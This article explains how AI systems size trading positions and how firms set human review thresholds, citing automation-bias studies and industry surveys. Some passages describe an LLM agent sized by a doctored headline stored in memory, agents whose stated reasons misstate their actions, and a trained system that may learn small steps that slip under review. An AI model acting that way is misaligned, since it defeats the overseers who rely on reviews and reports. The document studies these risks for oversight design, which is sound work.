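# AI position sizing at quantitative trading firms and the thresholds for human review

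## How a trading firm decides the size of a position

A quantitative trading firm buys and sells financial assets by rules that its staff derive from data and run on computers. The firm's position in an asset is the amount it holds (a long position, which gains when the price rises) or has sold without owning (a short position, which gains when the price falls). Position sizing means deciding how large a position should be, and is separate from deciding what to trade and how to carry out the order. The size of a position determines how much the firm loses when a forecast is wrong, so a firm that is right about most of its trades can still fail because one was too large.

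Computers have sized positions for decades, mostly by formulas that people wrote. AI systems can now size them in other ways, and a firm that uses one has to choose how much of the decision to leave to it. In one arrangement, the system sets and adjusts positions alone, and a person reviews a change only when it exceeds a certain size or level of risk.

### Who trades, and with whose money

A hedge fund invests money for outside investors. A proprietary trading firm trades with its own capital and, as Euromoney's *Proprietary Trading* defines the term, bears the risk alone. A bank's trading desk mostly serves clients by quoting prices at which it will buy or sell, and it holds what clients sell to it on its own books. Banks made more bets of their own until regulators restricted them after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most prominently through the US Volcker Rule. According to the Wikipedia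 article *Proprietary trading*, the rule generally bars banks from proprietary trading but exempts hedging and market making (standing ready to buy and sell).

These firms also trade at different speeds. In *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by US officials on a sudden swing in government bond prices in October 2014, Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues describe hedge funds as mostly low-frequency traders and bank dealers as a mix of fast and slow. Very fast automated trading is typically central to proprietary firms, which the officials call principal trading firms. By 2016, proprietary firms did most of the trading in Treasury futures and in the market where dealers trade Treasury bonds with one another, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Notice Seeking Public Comment on the Evolution of the Treasury Market Structure* (2016).

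The faster a firm trades, the less time a person has to review each decision. A fund that revises its holdings once a day can wait an hour for someone to approve a change. When a firm's quotes change many times a second, people cannot approve each change, so they set the software's limits in advance.

### From data to a trade

A trade passes through these steps:

data → signal → target position → order → execution → monitoring

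A hypothetical fund trades wheat futures, which are contracts to buy or sell wheat at a set price on a later date. Its data include prices, weather reports and a record of what the fund already holds. A model turns the data into a signal, an estimate of which way and how strongly the price will move. The sizing step converts the signal into a target position, the number of contracts the fund should hold given its capital and the risk it accepts. If the target is 500 contracts and the fund holds 300, the order is to buy 200. Execution software splits this "parent order" into smaller "child orders" and sends them to the exchange over the next hour to avoid pushing the price up. Monitoring compares the fund's actual holding with the target and tracks profit and loss.

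The same chain appears in Systematically Biased's *Building a Systematic Trading System With AI*, a practitioner's account of building a small futures system with an AI coding agent. The calculation at its centre is a subtraction:

order = target position − current position

The same subtraction applies whether the fund is opening a position or adjusting one. If the fund holds nothing, it orders the full target. If wheat prices later become less volatile, each contract carries less risk, so the sizing step may raise the target from 500 contracts to 530, and the fund buys another 30 even though the signal has not changed. Targets also shift when the signal changes or when the fund's capital grows or shrinks, so a position may go through hundreds of adjustments before the fund closes it. Most of these adjustments are small, and they are the decisions that a firm has the most reason to automate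 and that a person is least likely to look at.

The arithmetic depends on knowing the current position, which can be difficult. Systematically Biased describes a system that runs several strategies through one brokerage account. The broker reports only the account's total, so the software has to keep its own record of which strategy holds what. The system also saves each set of targets for review, and the execution step uses the saved copy instead of recalculating them. Otherwise, a person could approve one size and the software could trade another.

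Regulators also distinguish between choosing a quantity and executing the order. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, places research into what to trade, when and in what quantity in the "pre-trade" phase, before any order exists. Whether a person or an algorithm chooses the quantity has legal consequences. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets authority, treats trading as algorithmic whenever a computer algorithm determines the quantity of an order, even if a trader must authorise the order before it is sent. Automated portfolio rebalancing also counts, but software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not, provided the execution is not algorithmic.

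### Four kinds of sizing system

The oldest kind of sizing method is a fixed formula. In 1952, Harry Markowitz published a method for calculating how much of each asset to hold, and firms had decades to put such methods into software before people talked about AI agents. Even if the formula is a bad one, anyone who has the inputs can recompute the size and find out which input changed it.

Many firms now use machine learning to supply the formula's inputs. A model trained on past data forecasts an asset's price or volatility (how widely its returns vary), and a formula written by a person converts the forecast into a quantity. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body that drew on discussions with its members, found that supplying inputs to a larger trading system was the most commonly cited use of AI in trading. The forecast may be hard to explain, but the firm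 can later compare it with what the market did, and people can still read the formula that sets the size. Large language models can also supply inputs. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses them to turn news and analysts' reports into a measure of sentiment, but keeps them several steps away from any order because they are slow.

Reinforcement learning can replace the formula with a trained program. In training, the program tries out actions in a real or simulated market, receives a score such as its profit, and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the actions include how much to hold, the trained program outputs the position size directly. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) traces trading by reinforcement learning back to work by Moody and Saffell in 2001. FMSB describes a risk of this approach in another illustrative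 case, where two corporate bond dealers use reinforcement-learning agents that adjust their own prices and order sizes. An agent might treat a price rise caused by its own buying as a new signal and buy more.

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions, such as looking up prices and placing orders. It takes in news, company filings, market data and notes stored from earlier sessions, and generates text that can include an order with a quantity. It may forecast and size a position in one pass. *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes TradingAgents, in which several language models take the roles of a trading firm's staff and jointly handle forecasts, portfolio sizing and risk control. The survey counted 80 systems that output orders, position changes or allocations and that researchers had tested on past data,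 in simulation or in live markets.

The new development is that a position's size can come from a rule nobody wrote down. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* why this is awkward for reviewers. Existing oversight assumes that someone can inspect the logic behind a decision, that the firm's books are the system's only memory, and that the same inputs give the same output until somebody changes the program. None of these assumptions holds for LLM agents. An agent gives reasons in plain language, but these can misstate why it acted.

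Ren and colleagues use an invented trade to show how this affects size. An agent reads a doctored headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock and stores the belief that the stock has good prospects. Two days later it buys 2,000 shares, and two days after that it buys another 1,000. The second purchase draws on the stored belief, so the doctored headline has set both the initial size and the adjustment. Someone who looked only at the second order would see a modest addition to an existing position, with a plausible reason for it.

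A reviewer can check a position size set by a formula by repeating the calculation, but running an LLM agent again may produce a different number, and the agent's explanation is weak evidence of how it chose the first one. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the position is too large for the fund that day. This is a good reason to tie human review to size and risk, which a firm can measure without knowing how the system reached its answer.

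There is little public evidence that large firms already size positions this way. FMSB wrote in February 2026 that it understood firms were not using generative AI in direct trading, and the AFM wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. Ren and colleagues reported in November that some LLM agents do trade with real money, and pointed to live arenas where agents trade in public.

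### Limits, approval and supervision

A firm can place controls between the size that a system proposes and the trade that reaches the market. Gong writes this step as

q = Λ(D; A, S)

where D is the proposed decision, q is the trade that actually happens, and Λ stands for the firm's limits, approval rules and checks. A measures how far the system can act without a person's approval, and S how well people can see what it does and intervene. Two firms whose systems propose the same trade can end up making very different ones.

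A **hard limit**, which ESMA calls a "hard block", is a cap that code enforces. It blocks any order that exceeds it, whether a person or a program sent the order, and it applies at the last point before the exchange. FMSB stresses that such controls, which include caps on order size and on whole positions, stand outside the AI layer, so a fault in the model does not disable them. A trader cannot lift a hard limit alone; changing it requires a review that involves the firm's risk and compliance staff. A hard limit works at any speed because it needs nobody's judgement at the moment of the trade. But it must be high enough to allow every trade the firm might have good reason to make, so it also allows a wide range of unusual orders.

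A **review threshold** is meant for that band. It is a size or risk level above which a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. A firm can apply it to the target position, before any order exists, or to the order itself. The nearest official counterpart is ESMA's "soft block", which warns the trader when an order comes close to a limit. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them. They match a review threshold only loosely, because a trader may override a soft block and a firm may let the trader decide where to set it. The person already responsible for the order may therefore be the only one who reviews it.

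Under **prior approval**, often called "human in the loop", a person must approve before the system acts. Under **supervision**, often called "human on the loop", the system acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. Prior approval belongs between the target and the order, or between the order and the exchange. Supervision happens during execution and monitoring, when some of the trade may already have happened. ESMA describes supervision as a job for both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader. Their last resort is a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops trading.

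A review threshold requires prior approval for a system's larger changes and lets smaller ones go ahead under supervision. The hard limit caps both. The case for dividing decisions this way is that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, as IMDA, the Singapore government's authority for information and media technology, acknowledges in its framework for AI agents.

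The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed a similar scheme in July 2026 for AI agents across finance. According to Fintech News Singapore, a "disposition engine" checks each action an agent proposes, then approves it for automatic execution, rejects it, refers it to a person, or lets it proceed with a flag for monitoring. Rejection works like a hard limit, referral works like a review threshold, and flagging is a form of supervision. The scheme is not binding. According to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

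Any of these controls can miss a large trade that is split into pieces, because each piece can pass a limit that the whole would breach. ESMA therefore tells firms to apply their caps to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total. This rule applies within a single order, so it does not cover a position that grows by 30 contracts a day for a month, where each day's purchase is a separate order.

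A firm that adopts a review threshold has to choose the number, but it also has to establish who or what sets the position size, what triggers human review, and whether reviewers stop the positions they should. It also has to consider what happens to the market when many firms make the same adjustment on the same day, even if each adjustment is too small to trigger review at the firm that makes it.

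## A worked example: a fund that reviews only large changes

The fund in this example and its numbers are invented. Its net asset value (NAV), the value of its holdings minus its debts, is $1 billion. Software sets a target size for each position and revises these targets about 2,000 times a day. A person must approve large changes, and the rest go straight to the market. Whether this review protects the fund depends on how a position comes to be the wrong size, and the two best-known sizing formulas fail in different ways.

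### Two formulas and their weak points

Volatility scaling aims to give every position the same amount of risk:

position = risk budget / volatility

The fund's risk budget for each position is $5 million, measured as the standard deviation of the position's annual profit or loss. For a stock with a volatility of 25%, the formula gives a target position of $5 million / 0.25 = $20 million, or 2% of NAV. If the stock's volatility falls to 20%, the target rises to $25 million. If volatility instead doubles from 25% to 50%, the target drops to $10 million and the fund sells half its holding. The formula doesn't use a forecast of the stock's return, so its weak point is the volatility estimate. If the estimate is half the true figure, the position will be twice as large as it should be.

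The Kelly rule does use a forecast of the return. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the original in 1956 as a way to find the bet that makes a gambler's money grow fastest over the long run. The version for financial assets is

f* = expected excess return / variance

where f* is the share of capital to hold in the asset, the excess return is the return above the risk-free rate (what cash earns), and the variance is the volatility squared. With an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 25%, f* is 0.05 / 0.0625 = 0.8, so the investor puts 80% of the capital into the asset.

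Now suppose that the model believes the excess return is 10% when it is really 5%. The rule doubles the bet to 1.6 times the investor's capital, which means borrowing. To see the damage, one needs the long-run growth rate above the risk-free rate, which for a bet of size f is approximately

growth = f × excess return − ½ × f² × variance

The second term is there because gains and losses of the same percentage do not cancel out. An investor who gains 50% and then loses 50% has 75% of the money left. With the true excess return of 5%, the results are:

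| Bet (f) | Average excess return per year | Volatility | Long-run growth above the risk-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (half the Kelly bet) | 2% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 (the Kelly bet) | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| 1.6 (the Kelly bet for a 10% excess return) | 8% | 40% | 0% |

At 1.6, the investor takes on 40% volatility and does no better than cash in the long run. The average return is still the highest in the table because a few very lucky outcomes pull it up, so a reviewer who judged the larger bet by its expected profit would approve it.

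A fund with many positions would not put 80% of its capital into one stock, and the rule for many assets also accounts for how they move together. But overconfidence does similar harm wherever a stronger signal means a larger position, including when an LLM agent picks the size. One protection, which works on every trade and needs no reviewer, is to bet a fixed fraction of what the rule gives. Half the Kelly bet keeps three quarters of the growth, and if the model's estimate of the excess return is twice the true value, halving the bet reduces it from 1.6 times capital to the correct 0.8.

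### What counts as a large position

The fund begins with a review threshold of $30 million in notional value, the market value of a position regardless of its risk. A small biotechnology stock has a volatility of 80%, but the fund's model, trained on a few quiet months, estimates 20%. Volatility scaling divides the $5 million risk budget by 0.20 and gives a position of $25 million. That is under the threshold, so the fund buys the stock without review. At the true volatility, the position carries a risk of $20 million a year, four times the budget, and its size should have been $6.25 million. On the same day, a reviewer spends ten minutes on a $40 million holding of short-term government bonds, which have a volatility of 2% and so carry a risk of $0.8 million.

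The fund could measure size in other ways:

| Threshold on | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notional value | Positions worth a lot of money | Smaller positions in volatile assets |
| Share of NAV | The same, and it tightens when the fund loses money | Smaller positions in volatile assets |
| Contribution to portfolio risk | Volatile positions, and those that move with the rest of the fund | Positions whose risk the fund has underestimated |
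| Share of daily market volume | Positions that would take long to sell | Risky positions in heavily traded assets |
| Change from the last target | Sudden jumps | Slow growth |
| Running total of changes | Slow growth | Growth spread over a longer period or across different groups of assets |

A position's contribution to portfolio risk is its notional value times its volatility times its correlation with the whole fund. If the biotechnology stock's correlation with the fund is 0.5, the $25 million position accounts for $10 million of the fund's yearly standard deviation. A threshold based on this contribution comes closest to what the fund wants to control, but if it uses the same 20% volatility estimate that produced the wrong size, the position appears to be exactly on budget. The check needs a volatility figure from another source, such as the fund's risk staff. A notional threshold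 is cruder but doesn't depend on a forecast, so the fund has good reason to use both.

Market volume limits how fast the fund can correct a mistake. If $50 million of the biotechnology stock trades each day, and the fund keeps its own sales to a tenth of that, selling the position takes five days.

Thresholds on changes have a different gap. Say the fund requires approval for any single change above $5 million. Over two weeks, the software makes twenty purchases of $4 million each, all in different semiconductor companies. No reviewer sees any of them, and the fund has added $80 million, or 8% of NAV, to one sector. If each stock has a volatility of 25% and moves independently of the others, the purchases together carry a risk of about $4.5 million a year, which is less than the budget for one position. But stocks in one sector tend to move together. With a correlation of 0.6 between each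 pair, the risk is about $15.7 million.

A running total closes much of this gap. With a limit of $20 million on unreviewed purchases in a sector, the sixth purchase would go to a reviewer. The total should start from the last size a person approved. If it restarts every morning, a position can still grow without review for months. The fund also has to decide which assets to count together. A total by sector will miss purchases in different sectors that all lose money when interest rates rise.

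A model that updates its forecast a little each day will produce small steps like these without any intention to avoid review. Training could also encourage them. If a reinforcement-learning system earns less on trades that wait for approval, it may learn to make small changes more often.

### Twenty reviews on most days, 300 on the worst

On an ordinary day, 1% of the fund's 2,000 changes exceed a threshold. At ten minutes each, these 20 reviews take three hours and twenty minutes, so one person can do them properly. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 333 hours a day and require more than forty people.

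Then a shock hits the market and volatility doubles. Volatility scaling halves the targets, so a $20 million position must be cut by $10 million, twice the threshold for a single change. If 15% of the day's changes exceed a threshold, there are 300 reviews, or 50 hours of work. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Hiring enough reviewers for the worst day would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year.

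Waiting is a problem too, because the fund holds about twice the risk it intended until someone approves the cuts. It could skip review for all reductions, which is reasonable for one fund on most days. But a faulty data feed that doubled every volatility figure would trigger the same sales, and nobody would check them. And when many funds cut similar positions at once, as they did in August 2007, the selling itself causes losses.

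### How well people catch a bad proposal

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may approve a position that is too large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Review screens often have this problem because approving takes one click, while rejecting means working out a better size and explaining it.

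*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and real systems make far fewer errors, so the size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain. But a fund's reviewer would see a much longer run of good proposals before the first bad one.

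Training does not make people immune to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice.

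Larger samples are available for AI coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one partway through each session, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, since it published the results to explain why it was making the check the default, and the testers were not working on their own code. Still, the lower refusal rate late in a session suggests that a reviewer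 with 300 changes to check may approve bad ones more readily toward the end.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. This gives some support to showing people a few large decisions instead of many small ones, although people may simply disagree with plans more often than with commands.

However, people who receive fewer requests may not review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote rules about what the assistant could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. They received an average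 of 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The comparison is rough because each person's rules determined which requests that person saw.

In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% reported often approving at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more freedom approved actions without close review more often, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

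Experts can do better than this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not make the bad switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it is not comparable with the radiologists' figures. A fund could copy the study's design by asking the reviewer for a rough position size before showing the system's.

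The information shown to the reviewer also matters. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment with loan evaluators. The algorithm was already accurate, and the evaluators improved on it by overriding it in a few cases, but frequent overriding made decisions worse. They chose those few cases better when they could see the main factors behind a recommendation and notice that these did not fit together. At the invented fund, a reviewer who sees a volatility estimate of 20% next to a stock that typically moves 5% in a day has a reason to stop the trade that "$25 million" alone would not provide.

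A written justification may add less than the numbers do. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean pension savers one of two AI-generated portfolios, with or without a short rationale. The savers moved much of the way towards whichever portfolio they received, and the rationale made no detectable difference.

### What a clean record proves

After 25 trading days, the fund's reviewers have checked 500 changes and found no errors. If each change has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that all 500 are correct is (1 − p)^500, which is still 5% when p is about 0.6%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For the fund, that limit is 3/500 = 0.6%, or up to 12 errors a day in 2,000 changes. To bring the limit down to one error a day, the fund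 would need 6,000 reviews without an error. At 20 reviews a day, that would take 300 trading days, which is more than a year.

This assumes that reviewers catch every error in the changes they review. If they catch only a fraction c, the upper limit rises to 3/(n × c). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 500 reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 4.4%, or 88 errors a day.

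It also assumes that the reviewed changes are typical of the rest, but they are not, because the fund picked them for their size. The biotechnology purchase and the twenty semiconductor purchases don't count against the record because they never reached a reviewer. A record from 25 calm days is also weak evidence of how the model will size positions after a shock, or how a new version will size them.

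People will still take a clean record as a reason to raise the threshold. Each review takes ten minutes and delays a trade. A manager can add up the time and the delays, but nobody can identify the losses that reviews prevented by making the software's designers more careful. If the fund's NAV doubles and its positions double in size, many more of them will exceed $30 million, and the fund must either hire reviewers or raise the threshold. The pressure to raise it will be even stronger after a day with 300 reviews. Once the threshold is higher, there are fewer reviews, so evidence about errors builds up more slowly.

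Something similar has happened with coding agents, where users can loosen the rules themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of those users had rules that let almost any command through, and the share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. If a trading firm lets traders set their own soft blocks, as ESMA permits, they could gradually loosen them in the same way.

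A fund can measure its reviewers directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, proposes tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that reviewers approve proposals reflexively, the draft classifies the agent as one that handles the whole task and only asks for help, whatever its settings require. The draft also suggests occasionally planting incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch, and intercepting these proposals before they take effect.

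Planted errors would also let a fund give its reviewers quick feedback, which seems to help. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people in which a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection rate for faulty AI advice from 20% to 42%.

The fund has to review a random sample of the changes below the threshold to learn about them. Reviewing ten a day would add 100 minutes of work. If the reviewers found no errors in a year of 250 trading days, and missed none, the upper limit on the error rate for small changes would be 0.12%, or between two and three errors a day.

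## What trading firms say they let AI decide

The invented fund lets software adjust positions alone and sends only the largest changes to a person. No named large trading firm appears to have said publicly that AI sets its initial positions on those terms. Several have described how they use AI, most of them between late 2025 and November 2026. Nearly all of the work they describe is research, such as reading documents, suggesting questions and testing ideas, and a little is execution. In the few accounts that mention sizing, a person approves every trade or finishes the portfolio by hand.

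A firm could still be working this way without saying so, because trading firms have good reasons to keep their methods secret. Rivals who know a sizing method can copy it or trade against it. If other funds knew that the invented fund sells half of a position when volatility doubles, they could sell first and buy back after its sales had pushed the price down. If they also knew that cuts above $5 million wait for approval, they would know roughly how long they had to sell before the fund did.

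Trading firms have recently said more about how they use AI, mainly because they need to hire. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, explains that AI labs now compete for the PhD graduates whom quantitative firms once recruited with little competition. A firm that wants to attract engineers will describe its most impressive tools, but it gains nothing by publishing its position limits. Robinson gives an example from a New York conference in October 2026, a system at the market maker Citadel Securities that predicts which of the company's internal projects will run into trouble. Rivals learn nothing from this example about how the company trades. Public statements therefore probably overstate the share of AI work that goes into research.

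### The industry's own account

FMSB sorts the AI that its members use or are exploring into three categories. **Support tools** do office work around a trade, such as drafting research reports or turning a client's phone request into a trade ticket, and typically don't interact with the market. **Input modules** forecast prices, trading volume or liquidity (how easily an asset can be bought or sold) for other programs to use. **System logic** makes some of the trading system's decisions, such as which exchange to send an order to or how to split a large order. This category also includes bots that carry out a sequence of tasks on a person's behalf, but FMSB does not say whether any firm has used one.

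FMSB's review covers AI that influences client-facing pricing, execution and trading decisions, which fits a bank's dealing desk better than a hedge fund. None of its examples is a fund deciding how much of an asset to hold. A sizing model could fit under input modules if it only forecasts volatility, or under system logic if it picks the quantity. FMSB mentions investment strategies in which AI has broad discretion to invest, trade and monitor the results as a longer-term possibility.

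FMSB's main finding is that AI in trading does not run with full autonomy. The models sit inside larger systems, and human traders can intervene. FMSB also observes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, and the human role it describes is mostly supervising trades rather than approving them. A program that set 2,000 position sizes a day while a trader watched a screen would not count as fully autonomous, so the finding does not establish how much anyone reviews before a trade happens.

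The controls that FMSB describes as outside the AI include caps on orders and positions, price collars that block orders too far from the market price, and risk limits tied to the firm's profit and loss. FMSB wrote that firms do not currently use AI in these controls, and that it does not expect them to hand supervision to AI soon.

FMSB drew these observations from discussions with its members, including the firms whose practices it describes. It does not name the firms or report how many follow each practice. The members also have a stake in FMSB's conclusion that there is no clear need for separate rules on AI. Practitioners know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily learn, so the review is useful evidence of common practice. But it is weak evidence that no member does anything unusual, because a firm with an unusual and profitable system would have little reason to mention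 it to competitors.

### What the Bank of England found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, similarly saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published in April 2026). Firms had judged that the risks outweighed the gains in important uses because such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. The committee thought this could change quickly as the technology improved, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

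"Advanced" here means complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, but much of the machine learning that firms use is simpler. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one forecast. It made up 32% of reported uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the family that includes large language models. A fund could use gradient boosting to forecast volatility and size every position from the result without contradicting the committee's finding.

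The two regulators repeated the survey in October 2026, in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). This time they asked about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report several levels of autonomy:

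| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Nearest equivalent in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | A person chooses the size |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | The system trades within hard limits |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | A review threshold |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Supervision, with little or no prior approval |

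The 22%, or about 23 firms, is the closest official figure to the arrangement at the invented fund. But it covers every use of agents, so an agent that writes software and asks permission before deleting a file would count. Most of these uses have nothing to do with trading, and the most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding. The regulators also asked about sensitive activities, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. No more than 9% of firms used agents for any one of these or planned to in the coming year. For trade execution, that is at most nine firms, and the figure does not show whether their agents would also choose the quantity.

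These results don't show a trend from 2024, when 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. The 2024 figure is a share of uses and covers all AI, while the 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms and covers only agents. For example, a bank with 49 uses, the median for large international banks in 2024, could have one fully autonomous system, which would be only 2% of its uses. In the 2026 survey, the same bank would count in full as a firm with a broadly autonomous agent, if the system was an agent at all. Firms also reported in 2024 that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those, or 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone and people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones.

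The surveys also provide little information about hedge funds. Of the 118 firms that answered in 2024, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The other 31 included lenders, payment companies and exchanges as well as every asset manager, hedge fund and broker in the sample. The answers are self-reported too. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, takes the 2026 results to show that autonomous AI trading remains limited. This is probably true of the banks and insurers that dominated the earlier sample, but a handful of quantitative funds could be using it much more without noticeably changing the totals.

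Financial firms look much less cautious in a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. It found that 62% had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Much of the gap between this report and the UK survey may come from how autonomy is defined. In the UK survey, 46% of firms had agents that act within rules, 22% had agents that need approval for some actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones. If "autonomy" includes all three, then between 58% and 88% of the UK firms with agents had given them some, depending on how much the groups overlap. An agent reported as autonomous may therefore be a program that can do one thing within fixed limits.

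The UK survey also raises doubts about how closely firms watch their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report on the survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that bought its sizing model might be unable to tell on its own when the model was going wrong.

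### Bridgewater and Citadel

Among the large hedge funds, Bridgewater has made the strongest public claims about what it lets AI decide. In July 2024 it launched a $2 billion fund that uses machine learning as the main basis for its decisions, according to Claw Times, a news site summarising an industry analysis. In March 2025 Bridgewater's chief executive said the technology had produced "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", according to AI Street. Alpha is return beyond what the market provides. If the returns are uncorrelated with those of Bridgewater's human investors, the models must be making some decisions of their own, not just speeding up the staff's decisions.

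In other accounts of Bridgewater, people have the final say. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that the firm's dashboards force a portfolio manager to sign off on any trade the system suggests, but he gives no source for this. 凤凰网 reports that Bridgewater, Citadel, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. At the October conference, a Bridgewater team leader described a workflow in which agents propose research topics with supporting evidence and investors choose which to pursue. Robinson notes, however, that the document store behind this workflow also feeds AI-generated forecasts and investment signals.

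These accounts are consistent if the machine-learning fund's models propose trades and a manager approves every one, with no threshold for review. They are also consistent if the ban on AI deciding trades applies only to language models and agents, while older kinds of machine learning set positions with less review. Bridgewater has not made clear in its public statements which is true, whether the fund's models output a position size or only a forecast that a written formula converts into one, or how closely a manager examines a trade before approving it.

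Citadel has described a narrower role for AI. It gave every one of its equity researchers an AI assistant at the end of 2025, according to 赵's *“对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中*. Subramanian, a Citadel executive, said "we don't want PMs offloading their human investment judgment to AI", referring to the firm's portfolio managers. At a Bloomberg conference in October 2026, executives said some Citadel teams had built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which draws on a Business Insider report. The firm encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare them for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form an investment case alone. Its interim chief technology officer said strict controls keep agents inside designated environments.

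Citadel's statements about its fundamental teams, the people who study companies and pick stocks, don't apply to its quantitative strategies, where computers have long turned signals into positions. The firm has said little publicly about how those strategies size their positions. Ken Griffin, Citadel's founder, said in October 2026 that new technology had sped up the trading process and freed investment teams to spend more time on research. His remark suggests some automation between the decision and the finished trade, but it's unclear who or what chooses the quantity.

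### Research, execution and one case close to sizing

Man Group, a London-based investment manager, has a system called AlphaGPT that, according to Sury, drafts the reasons for trades and spots anomalies in unusual data sources before the data feed into live signals. These are research tasks, done several steps before anyone sets a position size. Greg Bond, the firm's chief investment officer, warned at the Bloomberg conference about "cognitive surrender", his term for employees becoming too dependent on AI output.

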